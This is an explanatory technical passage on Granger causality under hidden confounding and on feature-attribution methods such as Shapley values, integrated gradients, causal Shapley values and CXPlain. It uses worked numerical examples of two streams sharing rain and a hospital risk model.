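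Yin and Barucca (2022), in *Deep Recurrent Modelling of Granger Causality with Latent Confounding*, also used recurrent networks to account for a hidden confounder. They carried out the Granger test using two decoders, the parts of a network that turn its internal summary into predictions. Their model performed better than existing methods on simulated nonlinear series in which the confounder, like the rain, reaches the cause and the effect after different delays.

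Researchers can check the answer in these simulations because they know the true confounder or the true links, but they usually cannot do this with real data. A network can also fit a false confounder just as well as a true one. For example, a network given only the two stream levels could reproduce them perfectly with either hidden rain or a channel, so a good fit would not show which was right.

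State-space models make this problem precise. They have one set of equations for how hidden series develop and another for how those series produce the measurements. Elvira explains that in the standard linear version, replacing the hidden series with mixtures of them and adjusting the equations to match gives exactly the same distribution of measurements. This generally changes the links between the hidden series, so the data alone do not determine those links.

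The problem disappears if there are at least as many non-redundant measured series as hidden ones, and the researcher knows how each measurement depends on the hidden series. Otherwise, the researcher needs extra knowledge, such as which links are physically impossible. Researchers often choose the model with the fewest or weakest links, but many other models fit the data equally well. For the two streams, they might well choose the channel, which needs one link, over the hidden rain, which needs two.

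State-space models are more useful against measurement error, where each hidden series is the true version of a measured one. Elvira simulated a chain of five series with 500 observations each. At the highest level of measurement error, ordinary Granger tests found only 38% of the real links, though 94% of the links they reported were real. A state-space method found every real link, but only 31% of the links it reported were real. That low percentage is partly due to the cut-off for reporting a link, since many of the false links were small.

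### Looking for signs of a hidden cause

Some methods are designed to detect a confounder without reconstructing it. They rely on the fact that different causal structures can imply different patterns of conditional independence. Suppose a small dam releases water into the first stream only, in random amounts W that don't depend on the weather. A release should eventually affect the second stream if a channel connects the two, but not if they merely share the rain.

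In the system with hidden rain, the equation for the first stream becomes Yₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + Wₜ₋₁ + uₜ. Z, W and the noise terms each have variance 1, so Y now has variance 3. The comparison system has a channel. Its Y has the same variance, W contributes the same amount to Y, and Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁/3 plus independent noise. The coefficient of 1/3 makes the relation between X and Y the same in both systems. The error variances of the best forecasts of X are as follows.

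| Past values used | Hidden rain, no channel | Channel, no hidden rain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither W nor Y | 2 | 2 |
| W | 2 | 1.89 |
| Y | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| W and Y | 1.5 | 1.67 |

The records of X and Y still do not distinguish the two systems, but data on the dam's releases do. If a channel connects the streams, the releases help to forecast the second stream on their own, but add nothing once the forecaster knows the first stream's level. If hidden rain feeds both streams, the releases do not help on their own, but they do help when combined with the first stream's level, because they show how much of that stream's water did not come from rain. This second pattern is evidence of a hidden common cause.

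Search algorithms look for such patterns among many series. They first test whether each pair of variables becomes independent given some set of the others, and link the pairs that never do. They then use the patterns and time order to work out which links are causal and which must come from a hidden variable.

*Graphical Gaussian modelling of multivariate time series with latent variables* (Eichler, 2010) develops graphs for this purpose, in which dashed lines mark errors that may be correlated because of hidden variables. *Causal inference with multiple time series* (2013) outlines an algorithm for learning causal structures when some variables are hidden. *Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2014) combines a search algorithm from Pearl's work with Granger causality to study signals from different brain regions.

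These methods assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel each other. If the dam's water reached the second stream by two routes whose effects cancelled, the algorithm could mistake a channel for shared rain. The methods also need enough data to distinguish a weak relation from none. The releases in the table reduce the error by only 0.11, which a researcher with short records might miss.

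Even with unlimited data, some structures cannot be told apart. Chicharro and Panzeri give an example with three variables, A, B and C. A could affect C through B, C could affect A through B, or B could affect both. In all three cases, A and C are independent once B is known. Time order can rule out some of these alternatives, but without a variable like the dam, an algorithm may have to leave a link undecided. According to Elvira, two other search methods, tsFCI and LPCMCI, can indicate that a link may come from a hidden common cause, but they do not recover the hidden series or its links.

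### Comparing environments

The dam helps because its releases are a kind of natural experiment. Data from several environments, such as regions or periods, may also provide such experiments if something changed one part of the system in some of them. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces GRACE, a method that can use these changes even when the user doesn't know where they happened.

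In their retail example, consumer sentiment, which nobody measures, moves the sales of products A and B together in every region, while sales of product C have a real effect on sales of B. Looking for relations that hold everywhere, as some methods do, would not help, because the spurious relation between A and B is as stable as the real one between C and B. But if a promotion in one region changes how strongly C's sales affect B's, only the real relation differs in that region.

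For each link, GRACE estimates a coefficient shared by all environments and a deviation for each environment. Latent variables absorb some of the confounding, and penalties push most deviations to zero. Suppose that a link's coefficient is 0.7 in four regions, of which 0.5 is a real effect and 0.2 comes from sentiment. In the fifth region, a promotion cuts the real effect to 0.05, so the coefficient is 0.25. The deviation of −0.45 shows that the link is real, provided that sentiment contributes the same amount in every region and promotions only alter effects that already exist.

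Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified linear version of the problem, this procedure finds exactly the environments in which a link changed. The link must have changed in at least one environment but fewer than half, and the change must be large enough to outweigh the penalty. If the link never changed, the method cannot distinguish it from stable confounding. If it changed in most environments, the method may treat the altered value as the normal one. In a simulation with five environments, interventions lowered the true coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05 in the environments where they occurred. GRACE estimated the shared coefficient at 0.49 with one altered environment, 0.36 with two and 0.07 with three.

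The guarantee covers whether a link exists, not how strong it is. By the theorem, the shared coefficient in the retail example is near 0.7, the sum of the real effect and the confounding. The deviation shows that the real effect changed by 0.45, but not how large it was originally. GRACE's latent variables may remove some of the confounding from the estimate, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

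Zhang and colleagues compared GRACE with nine other methods. The table shows results for four of the ten methods on three of the tests. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen absent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The first test used simulated linear series with one hidden confounder. The second used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with one driving variable removed and various faults used as environments. The third used river-flow measurements from Germany, with an upstream site removed to create a hidden common cause. eSRU is a neural-network version of Granger causality that has no specific mechanism for handling confounders.

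| Method | Simulated series | Chemical plant | Rivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Granger test | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LPCMCI | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| eSRU | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The perfect score on the simulated series is not very informative, since Zhang and colleagues generated the data from the kind of system GRACE assumes, with only five measured series. The other two results are more impressive. But eSRU came fairly close to GRACE on the rivers and did better than LPCMCI on all three tests, so much of GRACE's advantage over the ordinary test may have little to do with its treatment of confounders. GRACE also did much worse in simulations where the measured series strongly affected the hidden one.

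The assumption of stable confounding is hard to defend for some of the data. In other tests, Zhang and colleagues compared dry periods with floods on German rivers. They acknowledge that these are not controlled interventions. A flood changes the rain, which is probably the most important confounder for river levels. In the two-stream example without a channel, the coefficient of X on the previous day's Y is the variance of the rain divided by the variance of Y. It is 1/2 in normal weather. If the variance of the rain rises to 4 during a flood, the coefficient becomes 4/5. Under GRACE's reasoning, this change between environments would count as proof of a real link, although neither stream affects the other. An engineer who sets the level of the first stream by hand avoids this problem because that doesn't change the rain.

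## How do attribution methods score inputs, and what does it mean to remove one?

A model's inputs are much easier to set by hand than the level of a stream. But a model may have hundreds of inputs, and the effect of changing one can depend on the size of the change and on the values of the others. Attribution methods summarize these effects as one number per input, called the attribution score. Most of these methods explain a single output, such as one patient's risk score, by comparing it with a reference.

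### From gradients to Shapley values

Suppose that a hospital's model computes a risk score from a patient's fever, x₁, in degrees above normal, and the number of extra tests, x₂:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₁x₂.

A patient with one degree of fever and one extra test has a score of 6, and a reference patient with neither has a score of 0. How much of the 6 comes from each input?

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. For this patient it is 2 + 3x₂ = 5 for fever and 1 + 3x₁ = 4 for tests. But the gradient only describes how the output responds to small changes, which is misleading when the output has levelled off. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at x = 1 is only 0.034,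 so the input looks almost irrelevant.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the levelling-off example, this gives the full 0.993. For the hospital patient, with the reference patient as the baseline, fever and tests rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient averages 3.5 for fever and 2.5 for tests. These scores add up to 6, the full difference in output between the two patients, whereas the gradients at the end point add up to 9.

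LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients, so it also works for models that have none, such as decision trees. It runs the model on altered versions of the case and fits a simple surrogate model to the outputs, giving more weight to versions that are closer to the original. The surrogate has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if input i keeps its value and 0 if a substitute replaces it. The coefficient φᵢ is the input's score. With zero as the substitute, the patient has four versions. The outputs are 6 for the original, 2 with only the fever, 1 with only the test and 0 with neither. If the original has a weight of 1, the two versions with one change have 1/2 each and the last has 1/4, the best-fitting surrogate gives fever a score of 4 and tests a score of 3. With equal weights, the scores would be 3.5 and 2.5. LIME's scores therefore depend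 on how the user defines closeness.

Shapley values come from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide a team's earnings among its members. In a model, the inputs take the place of the members. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The weight is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when input i joins, over all the orders in which the inputs could join.

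The patient's two inputs can be added in two orders. Adding fever first raises the output from 0 to 2, and then adding tests raises it from 2 to 6. Adding tests first raises the output from 0 to 1, and then adding fever raises it from 1 to 6. The Shapley value of fever is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and that of tests is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

These Shapley values match the integrated gradients, but the two methods can differ. For the model x₁²x₂, integrated gradients give the same patient's inputs scores of 2/3 and 1/3, while Shapley values give them 1/2 each.

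Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, members who always contribute equally get equal scores, a member who never contributes gets zero, and the scores for a combination of two games are the same combination of the two games' scores. This uniqueness is a large part of the method's appeal. However, an exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs, or about a million sets for 20 inputs. SHAP, a popular software package, therefore estimates Shapley values for most kinds of model, for example by fitting a surrogate of the same form as LIME's with specially chosen weights.

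### What takes the place of a missing input?

The model f(x₁, x₂) cannot run with one of its numbers missing, so in the example above, "without fever" meant with a fever of zero. A different substitute would have changed the scores. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) examined 26 methods that score or select inputs by removing them. It found that three choices define each method: how it removes inputs, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as the output or the prediction error), and how it summarises the results. To remove inputs, some methods insert zeros, some blur part of an image, some average over values from other cases, and some train a new model.

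A tiny example from Janzing and colleagues shows how much the choice matters. Two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal to each other. The model returns its first input:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁.

The model does not depend on x₂. When both features are 1, the output is 1, and we can calculate Shapley values for this case with four kinds of removal.

With a fixed baseline of 0, removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so x₁ scores 1. Removing x₂ changes nothing, so x₂ scores 0. With a baseline of 1, both inputs would score 0.

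Another option is to replace the removed input with a random draw from its overall distribution, regardless of the remaining inputs' values. The output without x₁ then averages 0.5 whether or not x₂ is present, so x₁ always adds 0.5 and x₂ adds nothing.

Conditional removal replaces a missing input with values drawn only from cases that match the remaining inputs. If x₁ is missing but x₂ is 1, x₁ must also be 1, so the output stays at 1. The average output is 0.5 with neither input and 1 with either or both. Whichever input is added first raises the output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. When both inputs are 0, each gets −0.25. The model never uses x₂, yet x₂ always scores either 0.25 or −0.25.

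Finally, a developer could train a new model for each set of inputs. Suppose the two inputs always match and the target equals their shared value. A model with either input forecasts perfectly, and a model with neither can only forecast 0.5, so the scores are again 0.25 each. If the developer only dropped one input at a time, as Granger's test drops one series, both inputs would appear to contribute nothing.

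| Substitute for a missing input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 1 | 0 | Why does the output differ from that of a chosen reference case? |
| Draws from the overall distribution | 0.5 | 0 | How does setting this input change the output, on average? |
| Draws conditional on the other inputs | 0.25 | 0.25 | How does learning this feature's value change the output one expects? |
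| New model trained without the input | 0.25 | 0.25 | How would the forecast differ if the developer had never had this feature? |

The last two rows agree because, if a model's output is the best possible forecast of the target under squared error, averaging that output conditional on some of the inputs gives the best forecast from those inputs alone. A perfectly retrained model would give the same number. In practice, the retrained model may be worse than the best, and it may depend on different inputs from the original. Retraining avoids running a model on input combinations that were absent from its training data, but it can take a lot of computing.

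Choices like these explain much of the disagreement between methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which dates from July 2026, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey classifies methods by five choices:

- what it means for an input to be absent
- the reference case
- the path along which a method adds up gradients
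- which altered cases count as close to the original
- for methods that pass a quantity back through a network's layers, what that quantity is.

If two methods differ in these choices, their disagreement is not evidence about the model. The survey therefore proposes a ten-item checklist of what researchers should report. Reporting these items makes scores easier to compare, but interpreting the scores causally would still require a separate causal model that includes any hidden confounders.

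### The case for intervening on inputs

When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it by conditional removal. That was difficult to compute, so they assumed that features were independent and drew values for the removed features from the overall distribution instead. Other researchers then looked for better approximations to the conditional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that this was a mistake because drawing from the overall distribution is the right method.

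Their argument depends on the distinction between features and inputs. Features may be correlated for any number of reasons, including a hidden confounder. But the program computes its output from the inputs alone, so the inputs are the only direct causes of the output. To find out what an input does, one should set it to a value and leave the others as they were. Typing a new number into a program changes neither the patient nor the other inputs. If T is the set of inputs that are present, with values x_T, then in Pearl's notation

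E[f(X) | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)],

where X_rest, the remaining inputs, keep their usual joint distribution. This is removal by draws from the overall distribution, which is why many researchers call the resulting scores "interventional".

Calculating the right-hand side does not require knowing why the features are correlated. In the example, conditional removal gives credit to x₂ because x₂ = 1 is evidence that x₁ = 1, an inference about the world that the program does not make.

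If an input's interventional score is not zero, the model depends on that input, meaning that changing it changes the output for some combination of the other inputs. But a model can also depend on an input whose score is zero. In a linear model, an input with weight b gets the score b(xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), which is zero whenever xᵢ is average, however large b is.

In one numerical comparison of the two kinds of removal, Janzing and colleagues repeatedly picked four of 561 features derived from smartphone sensors and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Interventional scores were closer to the true contributions than conditional scores were. But this doesn't independently support their view, because they defined the true contribution as b(xᵢ − average), which is what interventional removal gives for a linear model. The experiment mainly shows that the two kinds of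 score can differ on real data.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, takes the argument further. Suppose that f = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where the features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional score of x₁ is

φ₁ = b₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(b₂x₁ − b₁x₂).

If the model ignores x₁ (b₁ = 0), x₁ still gets a score of ρb₂x₁/2, which is 0.8 when ρ = 0.8, b₂ = 1 and x₁ = 2. Rozenfeld shows that the conditional score is the average of two causal scores, one assuming that x₁ drives x₂ and the other that x₂ drives x₁. He concludes that conditional removal treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed. This is a strong objection to reading conditional scores as causal effects, but a much weaker one to using them only to describe what we can infer about the output from a feature's value.

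### Replies in favour of conditional removal

Drawing from the overall distribution creates cases that could not exist. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem and gives the example of a driver's licence holder under 16. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with an input x₃ that is always the product of x₁ and x₂. Changing x₃ alone produces a combination absent from the training data, so the model's output for it affects the scores but reveals little about what the model learned.

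Interventional scores can differ greatly between models that give the same output in every case that can occur. In the example where the two features are always equal, the model 11x₁ − 10x₂ always gives the same output as f = x₁. At (1, 1), its interventional scores are 5.5 and −5, compared with 0.5 and 0 for f. The conditional scores are 0.25 and 0.25 for both models. Someone who thinks two such models should have identical explanations will prefer conditional removal.

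Developers can also exploit unrealistic cases to hide what a model does. Dylan Slack and others, whose work Kumar and colleagues cite, built models that discriminated on a protected feature in realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases that SHAP generates. As a result, SHAP's scores made the models look fair.

Whether an unrealistic case matters seems to depend on why it is unrealistic. If two features have always been equal because of one hospital's habits, they may differ at another. There, 11x₁ − 10x₂ could return 11 or −10 where f would return 1 or 0, and the large interventional scores would have been a useful warning. But if the software calculates x₃ as the product of x₁ and x₂, that relationship will hold at any new hospital, so it would make more sense to change x₁ and let the software recalculate x₃.

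Another reply is that interventional scores can miss indirect influence. A lender may leave a protected characteristic out of its model but include a close proxy, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. The protected characteristic then has an interventional score of zero, which could wrongly reassure an auditor, but its conditional score can reveal the connection. Chen and colleagues showed this with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received a nonzero conditional score because it is correlated with the inputs. They suggest using conditional scores to detect hidden bias, though they acknowledge that ordinary correlation analysis could also find proxies.

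Kumar and colleagues think neither kind of removal is satisfactory. Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst includes. In the two-feature example, adding a third copy of the same feature would lower the conditional score of x₁ from 0.25 to 0.17, although the model still returns x₁. The interventional score of x₁ would stay at 0.5. Conditional removal also requires estimating how the features depend on one another for up to 2ⁿ sets of features, and errors in those estimates affect the scores.

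The best argument for conditional scores applies when the question is about the data rather than the model. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the axioms of probability. If a model outputs the probability of sepsis given ten measurements, averaging over three of them, conditional on the other seven, gives the probability of sepsis given those seven. Averaging over the overall distribution generally does not. In the two-feature example, someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 can be certain that x₁ = 1, but interventional removal still gives an expected output of 0.5.

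Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of score on both kinds of problem. For a loan model, they set each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they chose the inputs by interventional scores. This is expected, since for their model these scores measure the effect of exactly that change.

Chen and colleagues also studied a problem where the question is about the data. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then trained a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because genes the lasso had dropped also received credit. But interventional scores improved too when the lasso was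 replaced with a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

This simulation had no hidden confounder of genes and drug response. If disease stage had affected both, many genes with no effect on the response would have predicted it, and conditional scoring would have assigned them importance too. The result therefore supports using conditional scores to find informative genes, which will include the causal ones only under favourable conditions.

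An analyst doesn't have to choose between the two. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the score into two parts, one for the influence of the model and one for the influence of dependencies between features. In the two-feature example, the interventional scores are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the dependence between the features shifts 0.25 from x₁ to x₂.

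### Attribution with a known causal graph

Conditional scores treat correlations the same whatever their cause. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, distinguish correlations with different causes by using a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they intervene on the real-world features. Setting the season to winter then also lowers the temperature, and the model's output reflects both changes.

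They illustrate this with a model f = bx₂, which ignores x₁. The features have mean 0, and among cases with a given x₁, the average of x₂ is ax₁. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ could have at least four causes, and the table shows the score of x₁ under each.

| Reason for the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ affects x₂ | 0 | abx₁/2 | abx₁/2 |
| x₂ affects x₁ | 0 | abx₁/2 | 0 |
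| A hidden confounder affects both | 0 | abx₁/2 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | abx₁/2 | abx₁/2 |

Only the causal score depends on why the features are correlated. It gives x₁ credit when changing x₁ would change x₂ and, through x₂, the output. Heskes and colleagues object that interventional scores do not account for such root causes. They trained a model on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared a day in October with a day in December. Both days were about 13°C and had a forecast of a little over 6,000 rentals. The interventional scores for the two days were almost the same. The causal scores also reflected that 13°C is cool for October and warm for December.

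All four structures in the table can produce the same data, so the user has to say which one is correct. Heskes and colleagues make this easier by accepting a partial order, such as "season comes before weather". For correlated features in the same group, the user must still state whether a hidden confounder or mutual influence links them. If the user wrongly chooses mutual influence, x₁ gets a score of abx₁/2 when it should get zero. Even a complete and correct graph is sometimes not enough, because some causal effects can't be calculated from observational data when there are hidden confounders.

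Causal Shapley values also take a long time to compute. Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, published in October, offer a faster method. In ordinary integrated gradients, each input moves independently from its baseline to its final value. In the causal version, part of a feature's movement comes from its causes in the graph. The score of feature i is

Rᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂xᵢ/∂α) dα + Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ)(∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα) dα,

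where the sum runs over the features j that i directly affects. The first term is the direct effect, and it counts only the part of xᵢ's movement that its own causes do not explain. The sum is the indirect effect. To estimate ∂xⱼ/∂xᵢ, the method trains a second model to predict each feature from its causes. Suppose that f = x₂, that x₂ is on average half of x₁, and that x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, with baselines of zero. Then x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets the remaining 1. Ordinary integrated gradients would give them 0 and 3.

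In simulations with known causal effects, the method ranked the features at the top of the graph almost perfectly. It took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. It also handled a real dataset with thousands of genes. To see how much errors in the graph matter, Michiels and colleagues altered the links between the main regulators in a simulated gene network. They scored how well the method found these regulators, from 0 (random) to 100 (perfect). With the correct graph, it scored 98. Removing three quarters of the links lowered the score to 70, and reversing three quarters lowered it to 51. Adding false links, up to three quarters of the original number, lowered it only to 94.

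A false link between two features can distort the scores if the features share a hidden cause. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false links do little harm because there is no relation for the second model to learn, so it sets their weights close to zero, but a hidden common cause does create a relation. Take the two streams that share hidden rain but have no channel between them. Suppose a flood model has two inputs, yesterday's level of the first stream and today's level of the second, and returns the second. If the user's graph contains an arrow from the first stream to the second, the second model will learn the slope of 0.5. When the first level is 4 and the second is 2, causal integrated gradients will give all the credit to the first stream, which affects neither the second stream nor the model's output.

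Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that if the graph omits the confounder and has no false arrow, their method counts the confounder's influence as part of the feature's direct effect. They also say the method is not meant for debugging a model's peculiarities.

Even with a correct graph, these scores measure effects on the model's output. Heskes and colleagues describe their scores as estimates of a feature's total effect on the target, but their formula averages the model's output, f, not the target. In the invented hospital, where the forecast is 0.5W, W has a causal Shapley value of 2 for a patient with four more tests than average, although extra tests do not lengthen anyone's stay. Adding severity to the graph as a hidden confounder would not change this score.

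## How was Granger's definition turned into a score for a network's inputs?

In 2018 and 2019, a group at ETH Zurich scored inputs by dividing up a model's accuracy among them, whereas most attribution scores divide up its output. As in Granger's definition, an input matters to the extent that predictions get worse without it. The group first built this idea into a new kind of network, and then into a tool for explaining existing models.

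### A network with built-in scores

Schwab, Miladinovic and Karlen (2018), in *Granger-causal Attentive Mixtures of Experts*, describe a network made up of small networks called experts, one for each input or group of inputs. Expert i receives only the input xᵢ and returns a contribution cᵢ. Other small networks, the gates, receive the internal states of all the experts and give each expert a weight aᵢ. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and with p experts the output is

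y = a₁c₁ + … + aₚcₚ.

Schwab and colleagues use the weight aᵢ as the attribution score of input i. Ordinary training gives the gates no reason to produce informative weights, and they may simply put all the weight on one expert. The network therefore has a second training goal, which works as follows for each training case:

1. An auxiliary predictor, a small extra network, forecasts the target from the internal states of all the experts. Call its error ε.
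2. For each input i, another auxiliary predictor forecasts the target from the states of every expert except expert i. Call its error ε₋ᵢ.
3. The difference Δᵢ = ε₋ᵢ − ε is the predictive gain from input i.
4. Dividing by the sum of the differences turns them into shares: ωᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + … + Δₚ).
5. Training moves the weights aᵢ towards the shares ωᵢ, while also moving the output towards the target.

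Suppose the error is 2 with all inputs, 5 without a patient's fever and 3 without the number of tests. The differences are 3 and 1, so the gates should learn weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

The auxiliary predictors play the same role as the full and reduced models in an F test. The method needs only p + 1 of them, whereas Shapley values based on retraining need a model for every set of inputs. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much accuracy drops without a feature is an old practice. They added the step of training a network to output this measurement along with its prediction.

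They also claim that the weights can "safely be interpreted" as importance because each expert receives only its own input. But the gates receive information from every expert. Suppose expert 1 always contributes 10, expert 2 always contributes 0, and a third input, the patient's ward, determines which of the two the gates favour. Changing the ward could then move the output from 10 to 0 even if the ward's own weight is close to zero. The second training goal discourages this, because the ward would have a large predictive gain if it were useful, but the design does not rule it out.

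One experiment forecast next month's demand for prescription items at medical practices in England, using 585 features in six groups, including past demand, weather and online searches. Adding the second goal raised the squared correlation between the gates' weights and the desired shares from 0.19 to 0.84 on new data, so the gates had learned to weight the inputs as intended. It also made the forecasts slightly less accurate, raising the average percentage error from 33.08% to 33.85%. An ordinary recurrent network was more accurate than both versions, with an error of 32.79%.

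In another experiment, Schwab and colleagues classified 801 tumours into five types of cancer from the activity of 100 genes. For each method, they searched the medical literature for support for its ten strongest links between a gene and a cancer. They found support for all ten links from their own network and all ten from a random forest's standard importance measure, compared with eight each for LIME and SHAP and seven for DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method. This is weak evidence about which genes a network depends on, because the literature shows which genes are associated with cancer, and a network could depend on others. Their network misclassified 2.16% of the tumours, compared with 1.10% for an ordinary network.

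### Scoring a model that already exists

A hospital that has bought a model can't rebuild it out of experts, so Schwab and Karlen (2019) adapted the method to a fixed model in *CXPlain*. They keep the differences and shares but drop the auxiliary predictors. To remove an input, they mask it by replacing its value with zero or with its average over the data, then run the same model again. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the average is not always a neutral choice, because a case made of averages can be highly atypical.

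The method runs the model on each training case once with all inputs intact, and once more for each input, with only that input masked. For N cases and p inputs, that takes N(p + 1) runs, so 1,000 patients and 20 inputs would take 21,000 runs. The model does not need to be retrained.

Computing the errors requires the true value of the target, which nobody knows yet for a new patient. Schwab and Karlen therefore train a second network, the explainer, to predict the shares from the inputs alone. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between two sets of shares:

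Σᵢ ωᵢ log(ωᵢ / âᵢ),

where âᵢ is the explainer's estimate of ωᵢ. For a new patient, the explainer produces all the shares in one run. If the true values are already known, as they often are during development, the developer can use the shares directly without an explainer.

The method works for any model whose inputs can be masked. In one demonstration, Schwab and Karlen explained a random forest that classified short messages as positive or negative by deleting one word at a time.

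They call the training goal "causal", arguing that Granger's assumptions hold for a model's inputs and output. But they also caution that the scores are causal only in the sense of improving predictive performance, and do not show real-world causal relations. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, similarly describes the score as the extent to which an input "causally contributed to the predictive model's output", measured by the decrease in error. But an input's contribution to the output can be very different from the decrease in error.

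### Usefulness and dependence

In the invented hospital, a model that forecasts the length of stay as aW, where W is the number of tests, has an average squared error of 2 − 2a + 2a². Masking W with its average turns the output into 0, and the error is then 2. The score is therefore

2 − (2 − 2a + 2a²) = 2a(1 − a).

The last column of the table shows the average squared change in the output when W is masked, which is 2a².

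| Output | Error with W | Error without W | Score | Squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5W | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5W | 3.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 4.5 |

The best model, 0.5W, scores 0.5. The output of the model W rises by one unit for every extra test, yet this model scores zero, the same as a model that doesn't use its input. Its output changes so much with W that its forecasts are exactly as bad as forecasting the average for everyone. The score measures how useful the input is for predicting the true target, which is different from how much the model depends on the input.

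A model like this could easily come from another hospital where doctors order tests strictly according to severity. There, W would equal S, and the best forecast would be W. If the invented hospital bought that model, an audit based on error differences would give the number of tests a score of zero, even though each extra test would still raise the forecast.

Some algebra shows when the two measures agree. Let f be the model's output, g its output after masking, and R the target. Then

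(R − g)² − (R − f)² = (f − g)² + 2(R − f)(f − g).

The left side is the score for one case, and the first term on the right is the squared change in output. If f is the best possible forecast from its inputs, its errors are uncorrelated with anything calculated from those inputs, so the last term averages to zero. The average score then equals the average squared change in output, as it does for 0.5W. So if a model is the best possible on the audit data, its dependence on an input can't go undetected in this way. The risk is greatest for models that are badly fitted or used in a new setting, which may well be the ones that most need an audit.

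### Negative scores

Individual patients' scores vary much more than the average score. For example, if two patients each had four more tests than average, the model 0.5W forecasts that both will stay 2 days longer than average. One stays 3 days longer than average. Without W, the squared error would be 9 instead of 1, so the score is 8. The other stays exactly the average time, so the error without W would be 0 instead of 4, and the score is −4. The forecasts were the same, but the scores have opposite signs because they also depend on how long each patient actually stayed.

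Negative scores are common even for good models. The score is negative whenever the patient's stay is closer to the average than to the forecast. In the invented hospital, this happens for about 41% of patients under the best possible model.

The formula for shares does not handle such cases. Schwab and Karlen describe the shares as numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, but this is only guaranteed if no difference is negative and at least one is positive. Differences of 3 and −1 give shares of 1.5 and −0.5, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is undefined for negative shares because it uses their logarithms. Differences of 1 and −1 make the formula divide by zero, because they add up to zero. Differences of −1 and −3 give shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so the input that worsened the forecast more gets the larger share.

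Schwab and Karlen state no rule for negative differences or for a sum of zero. Anyone who applies the method has to choose a rule, such as setting negative differences to zero, and that choice affects the scores. The earlier mixture of experts uses the same formula.

Shares also don't show the size of the effect. The hospital's model has only one input, so that input's share is 1 whether its score is 0.5 or −1.5. The explainer's last step, a softmax, forces its estimates to be positive and add up to 1. Even for a model with a constant output, the explainer would have to divide 100% of the importance among inputs that have no effect on the output.

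### Duplicate inputs

Suppose the hospital's software stores the number of tests in two fields that are always identical, and the model gives each a weight of 0.25. The output is still 0.5W. Masking one copy leaves 0.25W, which has an error of 1.625, so each copy gets a score of 0.125. Masking both raises the error by 0.5, to 2. The individual scores add up to only half of that increase.

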